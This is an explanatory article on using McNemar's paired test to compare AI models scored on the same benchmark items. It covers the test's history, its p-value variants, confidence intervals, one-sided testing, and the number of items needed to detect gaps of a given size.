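# McNemar's test for comparing models on the same benchmark questions, and how to report ties among several models

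## Why models scored on the same questions need a paired test

McNemar's test compares two proportions that come from the same cases. Medical researchers use it to compare two diagnostic tests on the same patients, and AI researchers use it to compare two models on the same benchmark questions.

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest kind, a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and its accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Leaderboards rank models by such averages. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) points out that a leaderboard without any measure of uncertainty can mislead, because every gap then looks meaningful. A model can score higher by luck if the benchmark happens to include a few more items that suit it. A statistical test measures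 how easily luck alone could produce a gap that large. When both models answered the same items, the test has to compare their results item by item to measure this correctly.

### Three models and 1,000 items

Take three invented models, A, B and C, and a benchmark of 1,000 items. A gets 800 items right (80.0%), B gets 785 (78.5%) and C gets 765 (76.5%). Behind these totals lie the item-level results, the record of which model got which item right. With three models an item can come out in eight ways:

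| A | B | C | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 687 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 127 |
| right | right | wrong | 45 |
| right | wrong | right | 30 |
| wrong | right | right | 28 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 38 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 25 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 20 |

To compare A with C, ignore B's column and add up the rows that agree on the other two. The result is a 2×2 table:

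| | C right | C wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 717 | 83 | 800 |
| A wrong | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| Total | 765 | 235 | 1,000 |

The 717 items that both models get right add the same amount to each score, and the 152 that both get wrong add nothing. The 35-item gap therefore comes entirely from the 131 discordant items, the 83 that only A gets right and the 48 that only C gets right. They make up 13.1% of the benchmark, which is the discordance rate for this pair. By a common convention, b is the number of items only the first model gets right and c is the number only the second gets right, so here b = 83 and c = 48. For A against B, b = 68 and c = 53, and for B against C, b = 70 and c = 50.

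The two scores on a leaderboard don't determine the 2×2 table. Accuracies of 80.0% and 76.5% would also fit a model C that succeeds only on items where A succeeds, which would give 35 discordant items, all in A's favor. If A and C instead never failed on the same item, the same accuracies would give 435 discordant items, 235 in A's favor and 200 in C's. A split of 35 to 0 is overwhelming evidence that A is better, while 235 to 200 is rather weak evidence.

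### Equal accuracy and the luck of the draw

A beat C on these 1,000 items, but it is uncertain whether A would also do better on other items of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the items as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats them as draws from a probability distribution over inputs. This assumption suits some benchmarks better than others, since the people who build them often pick the items by hand. But it lets us define "luck" as the chance variation in which items were sampled.

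*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Each model always answers a given question the same way, so a rerun would reproduce both scores. The lead of two still means very little, because a model that can answer half of the whole population of questions will typically score about five above or below 50 on a fresh sample of 100.

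The test's null hypothesis is that the two models have the same accuracy over the whole population of items. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the models are equal. When the p-value falls below a threshold, usually 5%, researchers reject the null hypothesis and report a difference. Kübler and colleagues remark that the 5% default has no deeper meaning.

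A significance test can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or type I error, is reporting a difference between models that are equally accurate. If the test is sound and the threshold is 5%, this happens in at most about 5% of comparisons between equal models. A type II error is failing to report a difference that exists. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If two tests both keep the false positive rate within the threshold, the one with more power is better.

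### What shared difficulty does to the error

The p-value depends on how much the gap between two models would vary from one sample of items to another. Write A and B for the scores, 0 or 1, that two models get on a random item. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Dividing this by the number of items gives the variance of the accuracy gap, and the square root of that variance is the gap's standard error. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two models' scores rise and fall together from item to item. For right-or-wrong scores, it equals the share of items both models get right minus the product of their accuracies. That product is the share both would get right if one model's success on an item were independent of the other's.

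A test that ignores pairing leaves out the covariance. For A against C, the two variances are 0.800 × 0.200 = 0.160 and 0.765 × 0.235 = 0.180, which add up to 0.340. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.84 percentage points. Dividing the 3.5-point gap by this standard error gives z = 1.90 and a p-value of 0.058, so the difference between A and C is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

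But the missing covariance term is large. If A and C failed independently, they would both fail on about 47 of the 1,000 items, but they both fail on 152. The covariance is 0.717 − 0.612 = 0.105, and subtracting it twice reduces the variance from 0.340 to 0.130. The standard error falls by more than a third, to 1.14 points, while the gap stays at 3.5 points. McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, therefore reverses the conclusion about A and C.

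Wang uses an analogy to explain why pairing gives extra precision. Suppose one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. Last year's exam may have been easier. If both students took the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap, so the ten points are stronger evidence that the second student is better. An analyst who leaves out the covariance treats the models as if they had answered different questions, and so, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice. A patient in a drug trial can usually take only one of the two drugs, as Williams (2026) notes in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, but any number of models can be tested on the same questions.

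All this depends on models finding the same items hard, and by and large they do. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the resulting gain in precision "free". Wang measured it on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many benchmarks. The variance of the paired difference usually came out close to the variance of a single model's score. For two models of similar accuracy that is about half of what the unpaired formula gives, and it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. (For A and C the correlation is 0.62.)

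There is also evidence that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, two models with no publicly stated connection. In one data set, there were about 22% of questions that both models got wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer, and also higher when both models were accurate. The formula depends only on whether both models fail, not on whether they give the same wrong answer, but this level of agreement is still hard to reconcile with models failing independently.

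Pairing helps most when one model is a slight modification of the other. Kübler and colleagues study models that have been compressed to make them cheaper to run. In a typical case, the original and the compressed version each get about half the questions right, and on about a tenth of all questions one is right and the other wrong. The true variance of the accuracy gap is then a fifth of the unpaired figure, so the unpaired standard error is more than twice as large as it should be.

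*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small and rather weak models, with accuracies from 24% to 29%, on 1,497 items from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Pairing lowered the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of model pairs that differed significantly at the 5% level was 5 out of 15 with or without it. A more precise test changes whether a difference is significant only when the difference is close to the threshold, as it is for A and C.

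### From psychology to speech recognition

Quinn McNemar of Stanford University addressed this problem in 1947 in the journal *Psychometrika*. In *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions or percentages*, he gave two formulas for judging the difference between two proportions measured on the same cases. He also pointed out that one of them has an equivalent in the chi-square test, a standard method for comparing observed counts with expected ones. Only the cases on which the two measurements disagree affect the result.

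Speech recognition researchers took up the test four decades later to compare programs on the same recordings. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, proposed it for programs that recognize isolated words. They limited it to isolated words because the test requires a program's errors to be independent, and in connected speech one misheard word can easily cause an error on the next. For connected speech, they offered a different matched-pairs test that does not require independence. Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, built on the proposal with paired tests that also use each program's confidence in its answers.

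By 1990, McNemar's test was part of an official benchmark. *DARPA Resource Management Benchmark Test Results June 1990* (Pallett, Fiscus and Garofolo, 1990) reported results for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on 480 spoken sentences, each marked right or wrong as a whole. A system from the company BBN got 426 sentences right, and one from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory got 427. Both were right on 399 sentences and both were wrong on 26. Only the BBN system was right on another 27, and only the MIT system on the remaining 28. The published table listed the result as "same". BBN also entered a version of its system trained on a quarter of the data. Only the full system was right on 53 sentences and only the reduced version on 11, and the test showed a difference.

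### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) compared McNemar's test with four alternatives that machine learning researchers were using. A learning algorithm uses labeled examples to build a classifier, which is a function that assigns an input to a category. Dietterich wanted to know which of two learning algorithms would produce more accurate classifiers, given only a small amount of data. This is hard to determine because an algorithm can look good through a lucky choice of test items or training examples, or a lucky random starting point inside the algorithm itself.

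To count false positives, Dietterich needed algorithms with the same true accuracy, so that every reported difference was a mistake. The first experiment simulated two algorithms with the same overall error rate, but one failed more often on the first half of the population and the other on the second half. A test sample with too many items from one half would favor one algorithm by chance.

The second experiment used real learning algorithms: C4.5, which builds decision trees, and the nearest-neighbor method, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Both ran on an artificial problem, a letter-recognition task and a set of diabetes records. Dietterich weakened whichever algorithm was better on each task until their average error rates matched.

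| Test | Procedure | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | One split into training and test data; counts the discordant test items | Never above the target level |
| Difference of two proportions | One split; compares the two error rates as if they were independent | Too many in the simulation, acceptable with real algorithms |
| Resampled paired t test | Many random splits; a t test on the differences in error rate | Far too many in the simulation, so Dietterich dropped it |
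| 10-fold cross-validated t test | Ten parts, each serving once as the test set | Acceptable in the simulation, up to twice the target with real algorithms |
| 5×2 cv t test (Dietterich's own) | Five random halvings of the data, with each half used once for training and once for testing | Acceptable in both experiments |

The more splits the researcher ran, the more false positives the resampled t test produced. The splits all reuse the same data, so enough extra runs make any accidental imbalance in the sample look like a real difference.

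The test for two proportions, the unpaired test that gave p = 0.058 for A and C, is more relevant to benchmarks. In the simulation, the algorithms failed on different items, so their covariance was negative. Leaving it out made the standard error too small, and the test reported a difference too often. With the real algorithms, false positives stayed within bounds, but power was low. Dietterich suspected that most errors fall near the boundary between categories, so that algorithms with similar error rates tend to have "very similar regions of poor performance". When models share their hard items, the unpaired test therefore tends to miss real differences.

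Dietterich recommended the 5×2 cv test when a researcher can run each algorithm ten times, because it is slightly more powerful than McNemar's test and also measures the effect of the training data. If each algorithm can run only once, McNemar's test is preferable to the test for two proportions, because only McNemar's kept false positives at an acceptable level throughout. However, a single run can't show how the result would change with other training data or another random start. Dietterich called the recommendations tentative because they rest on two algorithms and three data sets.

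Most benchmark papers compare finished models, which is an easier problem than comparing learning algorithms. Finished models are predictors, and Williams treats comparing predictors separately from comparing learning algorithms. Dietterich's list of nine statistical questions includes one about two existing classifiers when there is enough data for a separate test set, and he recommends McNemar's test for it. A claim that one released model is more accurate than another doesn't depend on how a second training run would have turned out. But variation between training runs matters when a paper trains one model with a new method and one without, then credits the method with the gap. That claim is about the methods across repeated training runs, and, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions, pairing the items does not settle it.

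## How McNemar's test is calculated

Items that both models get right add equally to each model's accuracy, so A and C are equally accurate exactly when, on a random item, A alone is as likely to be right as C alone. Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, each discordant item is therefore like a fair coin toss.

If the items are independent of one another, b follows a binomial distribution with n = b + c trials and probability 1/2, which is the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses. The probability of exactly k heads is

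n! / (k! (n − k)!) × (1/2)ⁿ.

This distribution has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The observed b lies (b − c)/2 away from the mean. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

With enough discordant items, the binomial distribution is close to normal, so z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the models are equally accurate. The McNemar statistic is z squared, or (b − c)²/(b + c). The square of a standard normal variable follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value comes from that distribution. A statistic above 3.84 (1.96 squared) means p < 0.05.

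This calculation treats the number of discordant items, b + c, as fixed, although another sample of items could have produced a different number. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) calls this conditioning on b + c. The false positive rate stays within its limit, because a test that wrongly reports a difference at most 5% of the time for every possible value of b + c also does so at most 5% of the time overall.

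### Where the agreeing items go

The statistic does not use the items on which the models agree, but those items do affect the accuracy difference, which is (b − c)/N, where N is the number of all items. If A and C had split 83 to 48 on a benchmark of 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the p-value would be the same, but the difference would be 0.35 points instead of 3.5. On a benchmark of only the 131 discordant items, the difference would be 26.7 points, again with the same p-value. Because the p-value does not measure the size of the difference, a report should give both.

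Kübler and colleagues show that deleting every item on which a compressed model and its original agree leaves the test's power unchanged. The number of items shrinks, but the accuracy gap grows by just enough to compensate. They therefore recommend removing items on which the two models are likely to agree, since items with agreement take computing time and add nothing to the test.

Nobody knows in advance which items will be discordant, so they tried to predict them. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, then removed the items that it always solved or never solved. This cut the benchmark from 12,032 items to 6,807, so a score on the shorter version is no longer an MMLU-Pro score. For one heavily compressed version of the model, the shorter benchmark still contained 2,116 of the 2,472 discordant items.

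### Four versions of the p-value

Researchers calculate the p-value in four common ways. The results differ most when there are few discordant items, so the example here has only nine, of which the first model alone gets 8 right and the second alone gets 1 right.

The version just derived is asymptotic, meaning that its normal approximation becomes accurate as the number of discordant items grows. The statistic is 7²/9 = 5.44, which gives p = 0.020, but the approximation may be inaccurate with only nine discordant items.

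One fault of the approximation is that the normal curve is smooth while b moves in whole steps. Edwards (1948), in *Note on the "correction for continuity"*, proposed an adjustment for this. With b + c fixed, moving one item from c to b changes the difference between them by 2, so half a step is 1. The corrected statistic takes off that half step:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here it is 6²/9 = 4.00, and p = 0.046.

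The exact version uses the binomial distribution itself. Nine coin tosses have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outcomes. Nine of them have exactly 8 heads, and one has 9. The probability of a result at least as lopsided in the first model's favor is therefore 10/512. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the second model's favor gives p = 20/512 = 0.039. In practice, software calculates this. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, passes b, b + c and 0.5 to the binomial test in SciPy, a Python library.

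The mid-p version counts the observed outcome at half its probability. There is one way to get a more extreme result than 8 to 1 and nine ways to get 8 to 1, so the one-sided value is (1 + 4.5)/512, and doubling it gives p = 0.021. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018) explain the reasoning. When the null hypothesis is true, an ideal p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. An exact p-value tends to be too large because it includes the whole probability of the observed outcome. Halving that part brings the average back to 0.5, but the test's false positive rate can then exceed the chosen significance level.

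| Version | p for 8 to 1 | p for 83 to 48 (A against C) | Fewest discordant items that can give p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.020 | 0.0022 | 4 |
| Continuity-corrected | 0.046 | 0.0030 | 6 |
| Exact | 0.039 | 0.0028 | 6 |
| Mid-p | 0.021 | 0.0022 | 5 |

If two models disagree on fewer than six items, the exact test can't give a significant result at the 5% level, no matter how large the benchmark is. With five discordant items, the most lopsided split is 5 to 0, which has a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six, a split of 6 to 0 gives 0.031.

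*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) retested two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, on sets of 18 or 20 items and compared the two runs with the exact test. All eight comparisons had p = 1. In seven of them, the runs differed on three items or fewer, too few for any split to be significant. In the eighth, Opus 5 changed its verdict on 7 of 18 items, but four changes went one way and three the other. A p-value of 1 in such a table is weak evidence that a model's answers are stable, and the count of changed verdicts is more informative.

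Statistics packages define a two-sided exact p-value in several ways. One doubles the smaller tail, as above, and another adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more probable than the observed one. These methods give different p-values for many tests, but Fay proves that they agree for McNemar's test because a binomial distribution with probability 1/2 is symmetric. Fay concludes that there is only one exact McNemar's test.

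### The sign test and the permutation test

For right-or-wrong scores, the sign test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test. In the sign test, an analyst takes the difference between each pair of measurements, drops the pairs with no difference, and compares the number of positive differences with what a fair coin would produce. Here, a positive difference is an item only the first model gets right, and a negative difference is an item only the second gets right.

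A permutation test estimates the exact test's p-value by simulation. If the two models are interchangeable, swapping their scores on any item should make no systematic difference. The analyst swaps the scores on each item with probability 1/2, recalculates the accuracy gap, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the real one, usually with the real gap added to the count. Swapping changes nothing on an item that both models got right or both got wrong. On a discordant item, it moves a point from one model to the other, so the item is equally likely to count toward b or c. The simulated b therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses, which is the distribution the exact test uses. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, also notes that the two tests coincide for right-or-wrong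 scores.

The permutation test's p-value has a small error when the number of random swaps is limited. On the same artificial right-or-wrong data, Kübler and colleagues got p = 0.2201 from the binomial calculation and 0.2192 from the permutations.

The permutation test is more useful when items carry partial credit. Kübler and colleagues scored answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, by how much their wording overlapped with a correct answer. For one compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B, the permutation test gave p = 0.0014. Converting each score to right or wrong first, with a cutoff at 0.5, discarded most of the evidence and raised the p-value to 0.047.

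### A against C, with a confidence interval

For A against C, b = 83 and c = 48, so the statistic is 35²/131 = 9.35 and p = 0.0022. If A and C were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 450 samples of items. The unpaired test gave p = 0.058 for the same two models. The evidence of a difference is weaker for the other two pairs, with a statistic of 1.86 for A against B (p = 0.17) and 3.33 for B against C (p = 0.068).

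A confidence interval shows which true differences are compatible with the data. The standard 95% interval for a paired difference is

(b − c)/N ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

The part after 1.96 is the standard error. For A and C it is √(131 − 1.225)/1,000, or 1.14 points, the same as the covariance formula gave. The interval is 3.5 ± 2.2 points, or 1.3 to 5.7. A is very probably better than C on items of this kind, but a lead of 1.5 points fits the data about as well as a lead of 5.5.

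The test and the interval use slightly different standard errors. The test assumes that the models are equal, which makes the expected value of b − c zero, so its standard error omits the term (b − c)²/N. The interval does not make this assumption, so its standard error includes the term. The term is tiny when the gap is small and the benchmark is large, but in a borderline case the interval can exclude zero while the test falls just short of significance.

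This simple interval works badly on small samples. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated how often ten kinds of 95% interval contain the true difference, using 9,100 combinations of true probabilities and sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs. The simple interval contained it only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst case. The interval can also include impossible values. If one model alone is right on 98 of 100 items and the two agree on the remaining 2, it runs from 95.3 to 100.7 points, although the difference can't exceed 100. If two models agree on all of 54 items, the interval has zero width, even though agreement on 54 items doesn't prove that the models are exactly equal.

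Newcombe recommends better intervals, including one that is simple enough to calculate directly. It combines a Wilson score interval for each model's accuracy, allowing for the correlation between the models. This combined interval contained the true difference 97% of the time on average and 90% in the worst case. If the two models that agree on all 54 items both got everything right, it extends about 6.6 points either side of zero. For A and C, the choice of interval hardly matters because the end points differ by about 0.02 points or less. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports a Newcombe interval next to the exact test for its sets of 18 and 20 items, which are small enough for the choice to matter.

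### When a one-sided test is legitimate

All the p-values so far are two-sided, so they count lopsided results in either direction. A one-sided test counts only results that favor one particular model. If the observed gap favors that model, the exact and asymptotic p-values are half as large. For B against C, the asymptotic p-value falls from 0.068 to 0.034, and the difference becomes significant at the 5% level.

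A one-sided test is legitimate when the analyst chose the direction before seeing the results, and when a gap in the other direction would lead to the same conclusion as no gap. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test to check whether compressing a model made it worse, because an engineer would deploy the compressed model whether it seemed to have improved or stayed the same. They describe this as a deliberate choice that makes the test more sensitive to degradation.

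Their results show that the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test can change the conclusion. They stored part of the working memory of Llama-3.3 70B in a less precise number format and compared the two versions on 20,282 items from five benchmarks. Only the original was right on 453 items, and only the modified version on 395, a drop of 0.29 points. The one-sided p-value was 0.0251, and they count the drop as a detected degradation. A two-sided test on the same counts would give 0.0502, just above the common 0.05 threshold. For the smaller Llama-3.1 8B, the same change caused a drop of 0.79 points, with only the original right on 1,241 items and only the modified version on 1,042. The one-sided p-value was 0.000017, which would be far below any usual threshold even if doubled for a two-sided test.

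A leaderboard has no such preferred direction. If C had beaten B by two points, C's developer would have wanted to report it, and readers would have wanted to know. Someone who checks the scores first and then tests only whether the leading model is better will report a difference in up to 10% of comparisons between equal models, because either model can lead by chance.

### Which version to use

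*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the traditional textbook advice on choosing between the asymptotic and exact tests is wrong. Textbooks advise the asymptotic test for large samples and the exact test for small ones, on the grounds that the normal approximation is unreliable with little data.

They calculated false positive rates at a 5% threshold in 9,595 scenarios, all with equal true proportions. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 values of the success probability from 0 to 1, and five strengths of association between the two measurements. Because they added up the probabilities of all possible outcomes, their figures contain no simulation error. They also included a fifth test, the exact unconditional test. It considers every table that N pairs could produce, not just those with the observed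 number of discordant pairs, and uses the discordance rate that makes the p-value largest.

| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% | 42 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | none | 50 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | none | 49 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | none | 43 |
| Exact unconditional | 3.7% | 4.95% | none | 43 |

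The last column assumes a true difference of 25 points and is averaged over 15 settings. It is useful for comparing the versions, but Fagerland and colleagues warn against using it to plan a study.

The asymptotic test's false positive rate sometimes exceeds 5%, but only slightly. It did so in 4% of the scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs and in 52% of those with 65 to 100. The exact test's false positive rate was often less than half of what the user had allowed, so it has less power to detect real differences. For example, among 161 cancer patients, 6 had a complete response only before a further course of treatment and 16 only after it. The exact test gives p = 0.053 for this difference and the asymptotic test gives p = 0.033.

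The exact test is cautious because its p-value can take only a few values. With eight discordant items, a split of 7 to 1 has p = 0.070, so only 8 to 0 is significant at the 5% level, and equal models produce a split that extreme just 0.8% of the time. With nine items, 8 to 1 is also significant, and the false positive rate rises to 3.9%. Both rates are below 5% because no split has a p-value close to 0.05.

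Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test in any situation. They also recommend the exact unconditional test, but it is far harder to calculate and performs almost no better. The asymptotic test is fine for anyone who can accept a false positive rate that often slightly exceeds 5%. They advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity-corrected test. The corrected test is the hardest to justify, since it only approximates the exact test and lacks that test's guarantee on the false positive rate. Their scenarios include many success probabilities close to 0 or 1, where discordant pairs are rare, and they note that false positive rates in a typical study are probably closer to 5% than their averages suggest.

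Benchmarks usually have more items than that. Kotawala simulated pairs of models on 500 items, with accuracies of 50%, 70% or 90% and varying correlations between the models. The false positive rates of all four versions were within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the true difference was large enough for a theoretical power of 80%, the median power was 79% for the asymptotic and mid-p tests and 76% for the exact and corrected tests. That loss is modest, but in the least favorable setting the exact and corrected tests fell about ten points short of 80%.

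The accuracy of these approximations depends on the number of discordant items, and a benchmark of 1,000 items with a discordance rate of 2% has only about 20. The steps are still noticeable with 131 discordant items, as for A and C. With that many, the asymptotic test finds a difference when the split is 77 to 54 or wider, which gives it a false positive rate of 5.4%. The exact test requires a split of at least 78 to 53, and its rate is 3.6%.

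In one real comparison, the versions of the test fell on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala compared two small models on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 items in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text. Google's Gemma-7B scored 82.47% and Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 82.02%, with b = 295 and c = 249. The asymptotic and mid-p tests both give p = 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. Kotawala examined seven pairs of models with gaps of at most two points, and the versions disagreed only on this pair.

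Both results are weak evidence, because a change in one item out of ten thousand can move the p-value across 0.05. Only Gemma-7B answered 295 of the items correctly. If only Llama-3-8B had answered one of those correctly instead, the asymptotic p-value would have been 0.059. It is therefore sensible to report a gap of 0.46 points with a p-value of about 0.05.

There is still a good case for the exact test, because its false positive rate can't exceed the threshold for any number of discordant items, as long as the items are independent. The mid-p test stayed below 5% in every scenario that Fagerland and colleagues tried, but that doesn't guarantee it will in others. Kübler and colleagues consider a test useful only if it controls false positives, and a team that has to defend each reported difference may reasonably accept a loss of a few points of power in exchange for a guarantee. The exact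 test loses more power when there are few discordant items, so the mid-p test looks like the better default in that case.

Current papers use different versions of the test. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the asymptotic version to compare each model's results on the same prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the continuity correction, and *MameLoshnLM* uses the exact test. Software defaults may explain some of this variation. The standard McNemar function in the statistics language R applies the continuity correction unless the user turns it off. Fay shows that for a split of 9 to 2, this default gives p = 0.070, while the uncorrected version gives 0.035. The exact test gives 0.065.

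With results like these, an analyst who calculates several versions of the test can pick the verdict, so the version has to be chosen before seeing the data. Switching between versions does limited damage, because even the most lenient has a false positive rate close to 5%. Choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided test after seeing the scores is much worse, since it can double that rate. *Maya a1* (2026) set its significance threshold at 1% and its smallest difference of practical interest at 5 points before calculating the results of a proposed fix to a model, and it compares models with the exact two-sided test. Another safeguard is to publish item-level results, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* does for all 19 of its models, so that any reader can count b and c and apply a different version.

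## How small a gap a benchmark can detect

In the three-model example with 1,000 items, McNemar's test shows a significant difference between A and C, but not between A and B or between B and C. When a difference isn't significant, the two models may be equally accurate, or the benchmark may have too few items to detect the gap between them. Researchers can calculate beforehand how many items they need to detect a gap of a given size, usually aiming for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

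### The required number of items

The calculation starts from the standard error of the observed gap, the same one as in the confidence interval for A and C. Since b + c is N times the discordance rate and b − c is N times the gap, it can be written as

√((discordance rate − gap²) / N).

The test reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap lands above that threshold in half of all samples and below it in the other half, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls no further than that below its mean 80% of the time. Setting the gap equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for N gives

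N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (discordance rate − gap²) / gap².

The first factor is about 7.85. The table applies the formula to the three invented models, assuming their true gaps equal the observed ones. The last column ignores the pairing, as a test for two independent proportions would.

| Pair | Discordance rate | Gap | Items needed | Items needed without pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12.1% | 1.5 points | 4,200 | 11,500 |
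| B against C | 12.0% | 2.0 points | 2,350 | 6,850 |
| A against C | 13.1% | 3.5 points | 830 | 2,200 |

The gap enters the formula squared, so half the gap takes about four times as many items.

When a benchmark's size N is already fixed, the formula gives the smallest true gap that the test detects with 80% power, often called the minimum detectable effect. With 1,000 items and a discordance rate of 12%, it is about 3.1 points. An observed gap of about 2.2 points is enough for significance, but a true gap of that size would produce a smaller observed gap, and so miss significance, in about half of all samples. The test detects a true gap of 1 point about 15% of the time, 2 points 45%, 3 points 78% and 4 points 96%.

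Miller gives a more general version of the formula, which replaces the discordance term with the variance of the paired difference. In Miller's example, that variance is 1/9, and detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, the documentation of a sample-size program, describes two slightly more careful approximations. Connor's (1987) accounts for the gap² term that the test's standard error leaves out because it assumes the models are equally accurate. This adds about five items to the number needed to compare A and B. Miettinen's (1968) is usually a little more accurate but can give too few items, whereas Connor's tends to give too many. The program can also calculate the power exactly by averaging the power for every possible number of discordant items, weighted by the probability of each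 number.

The formula also works on real results. Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, calculated N for each pair, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the benchmark's items. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. The rate fell to 69% to 72% with a fifth fewer items and rose to 88% or 89% with a fifth more.

### Two mistakes with sample-size calculators

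Many calculators assume two independent groups, and for models that share their items they usually ask for too much. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, presents a Python library for comparing language models whose standard power calculation is of this kind, though users can switch to a simulation that allows for shared difficulty. On 40 real pairs of models, Kotawala found that the unpaired requirement was typically 2.15 times the paired one, and between 1.3 and 5.4 times in the extreme cases. The ratio is close to 1/(1 − correlation), where the correlation is between the two models' scores. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula assumes a paired analysis and subtracts the covariance.)

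The other mistake leads to a benchmark that is too small. A user who has only an unpaired calculator may multiply its answer by (1 − correlation) to allow for the pairing. This works if the calculator's answer includes the variance of both models' scores. Some formulas include only one. Cohen's 1988 textbook, for example, has a formula that gives 7.85/h², where h is a measure of the difference between two proportions:

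h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

When both accuracies are close to p, h² is approximately gap²/(p(1 − p)). The shortcut therefore gives

7.85 × p(1 − p) × (1 − correlation) / gap².

But the variance of the paired difference is about 2p(1 − p)(1 − correlation), so the test needs twice as many items as the shortcut gives. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.30. The formula gives 736 items, and the shortcut multiplies this by 1 − 0.30 to get 515. The test needs 1,028 items, and with only 515 its power is about 51% instead of 80%.

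Kotawala says two popular calculators, R's pwr package and G*Power, return the smaller figure. This seems to be wrong for pwr. The package's vignette uses the two-sample function to compare proportions of 55% and 50% and gets 1,565 per group, which is 2 × 7.85/h². Multiplying that by (1 − correlation) gives about the right number. The package's one-sample function does use 7.85/h², so anyone who uses it will still get the smaller figure.

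The shortcut is avoidable, since the G*Power manual (2017) lists a separate procedure for McNemar's test and SAS has one too. Kotawala claims only that the tools make the error easy to make, not that published evaluations contain it.

### Why size alone does not fix the power

Two benchmarks with the same number of items can differ greatly in what they detect, and so can one benchmark used on different pairs of models. This table gives the smallest gap, in points, that the test detects with 80% power:

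| Number of items | 5% discordant | 12% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 164 (HumanEval) | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 (the three-model example) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 12,032 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified are programming benchmarks. The first figure in the HumanEval row is rough because the normal approximation is inaccurate with only about eight discordant items.

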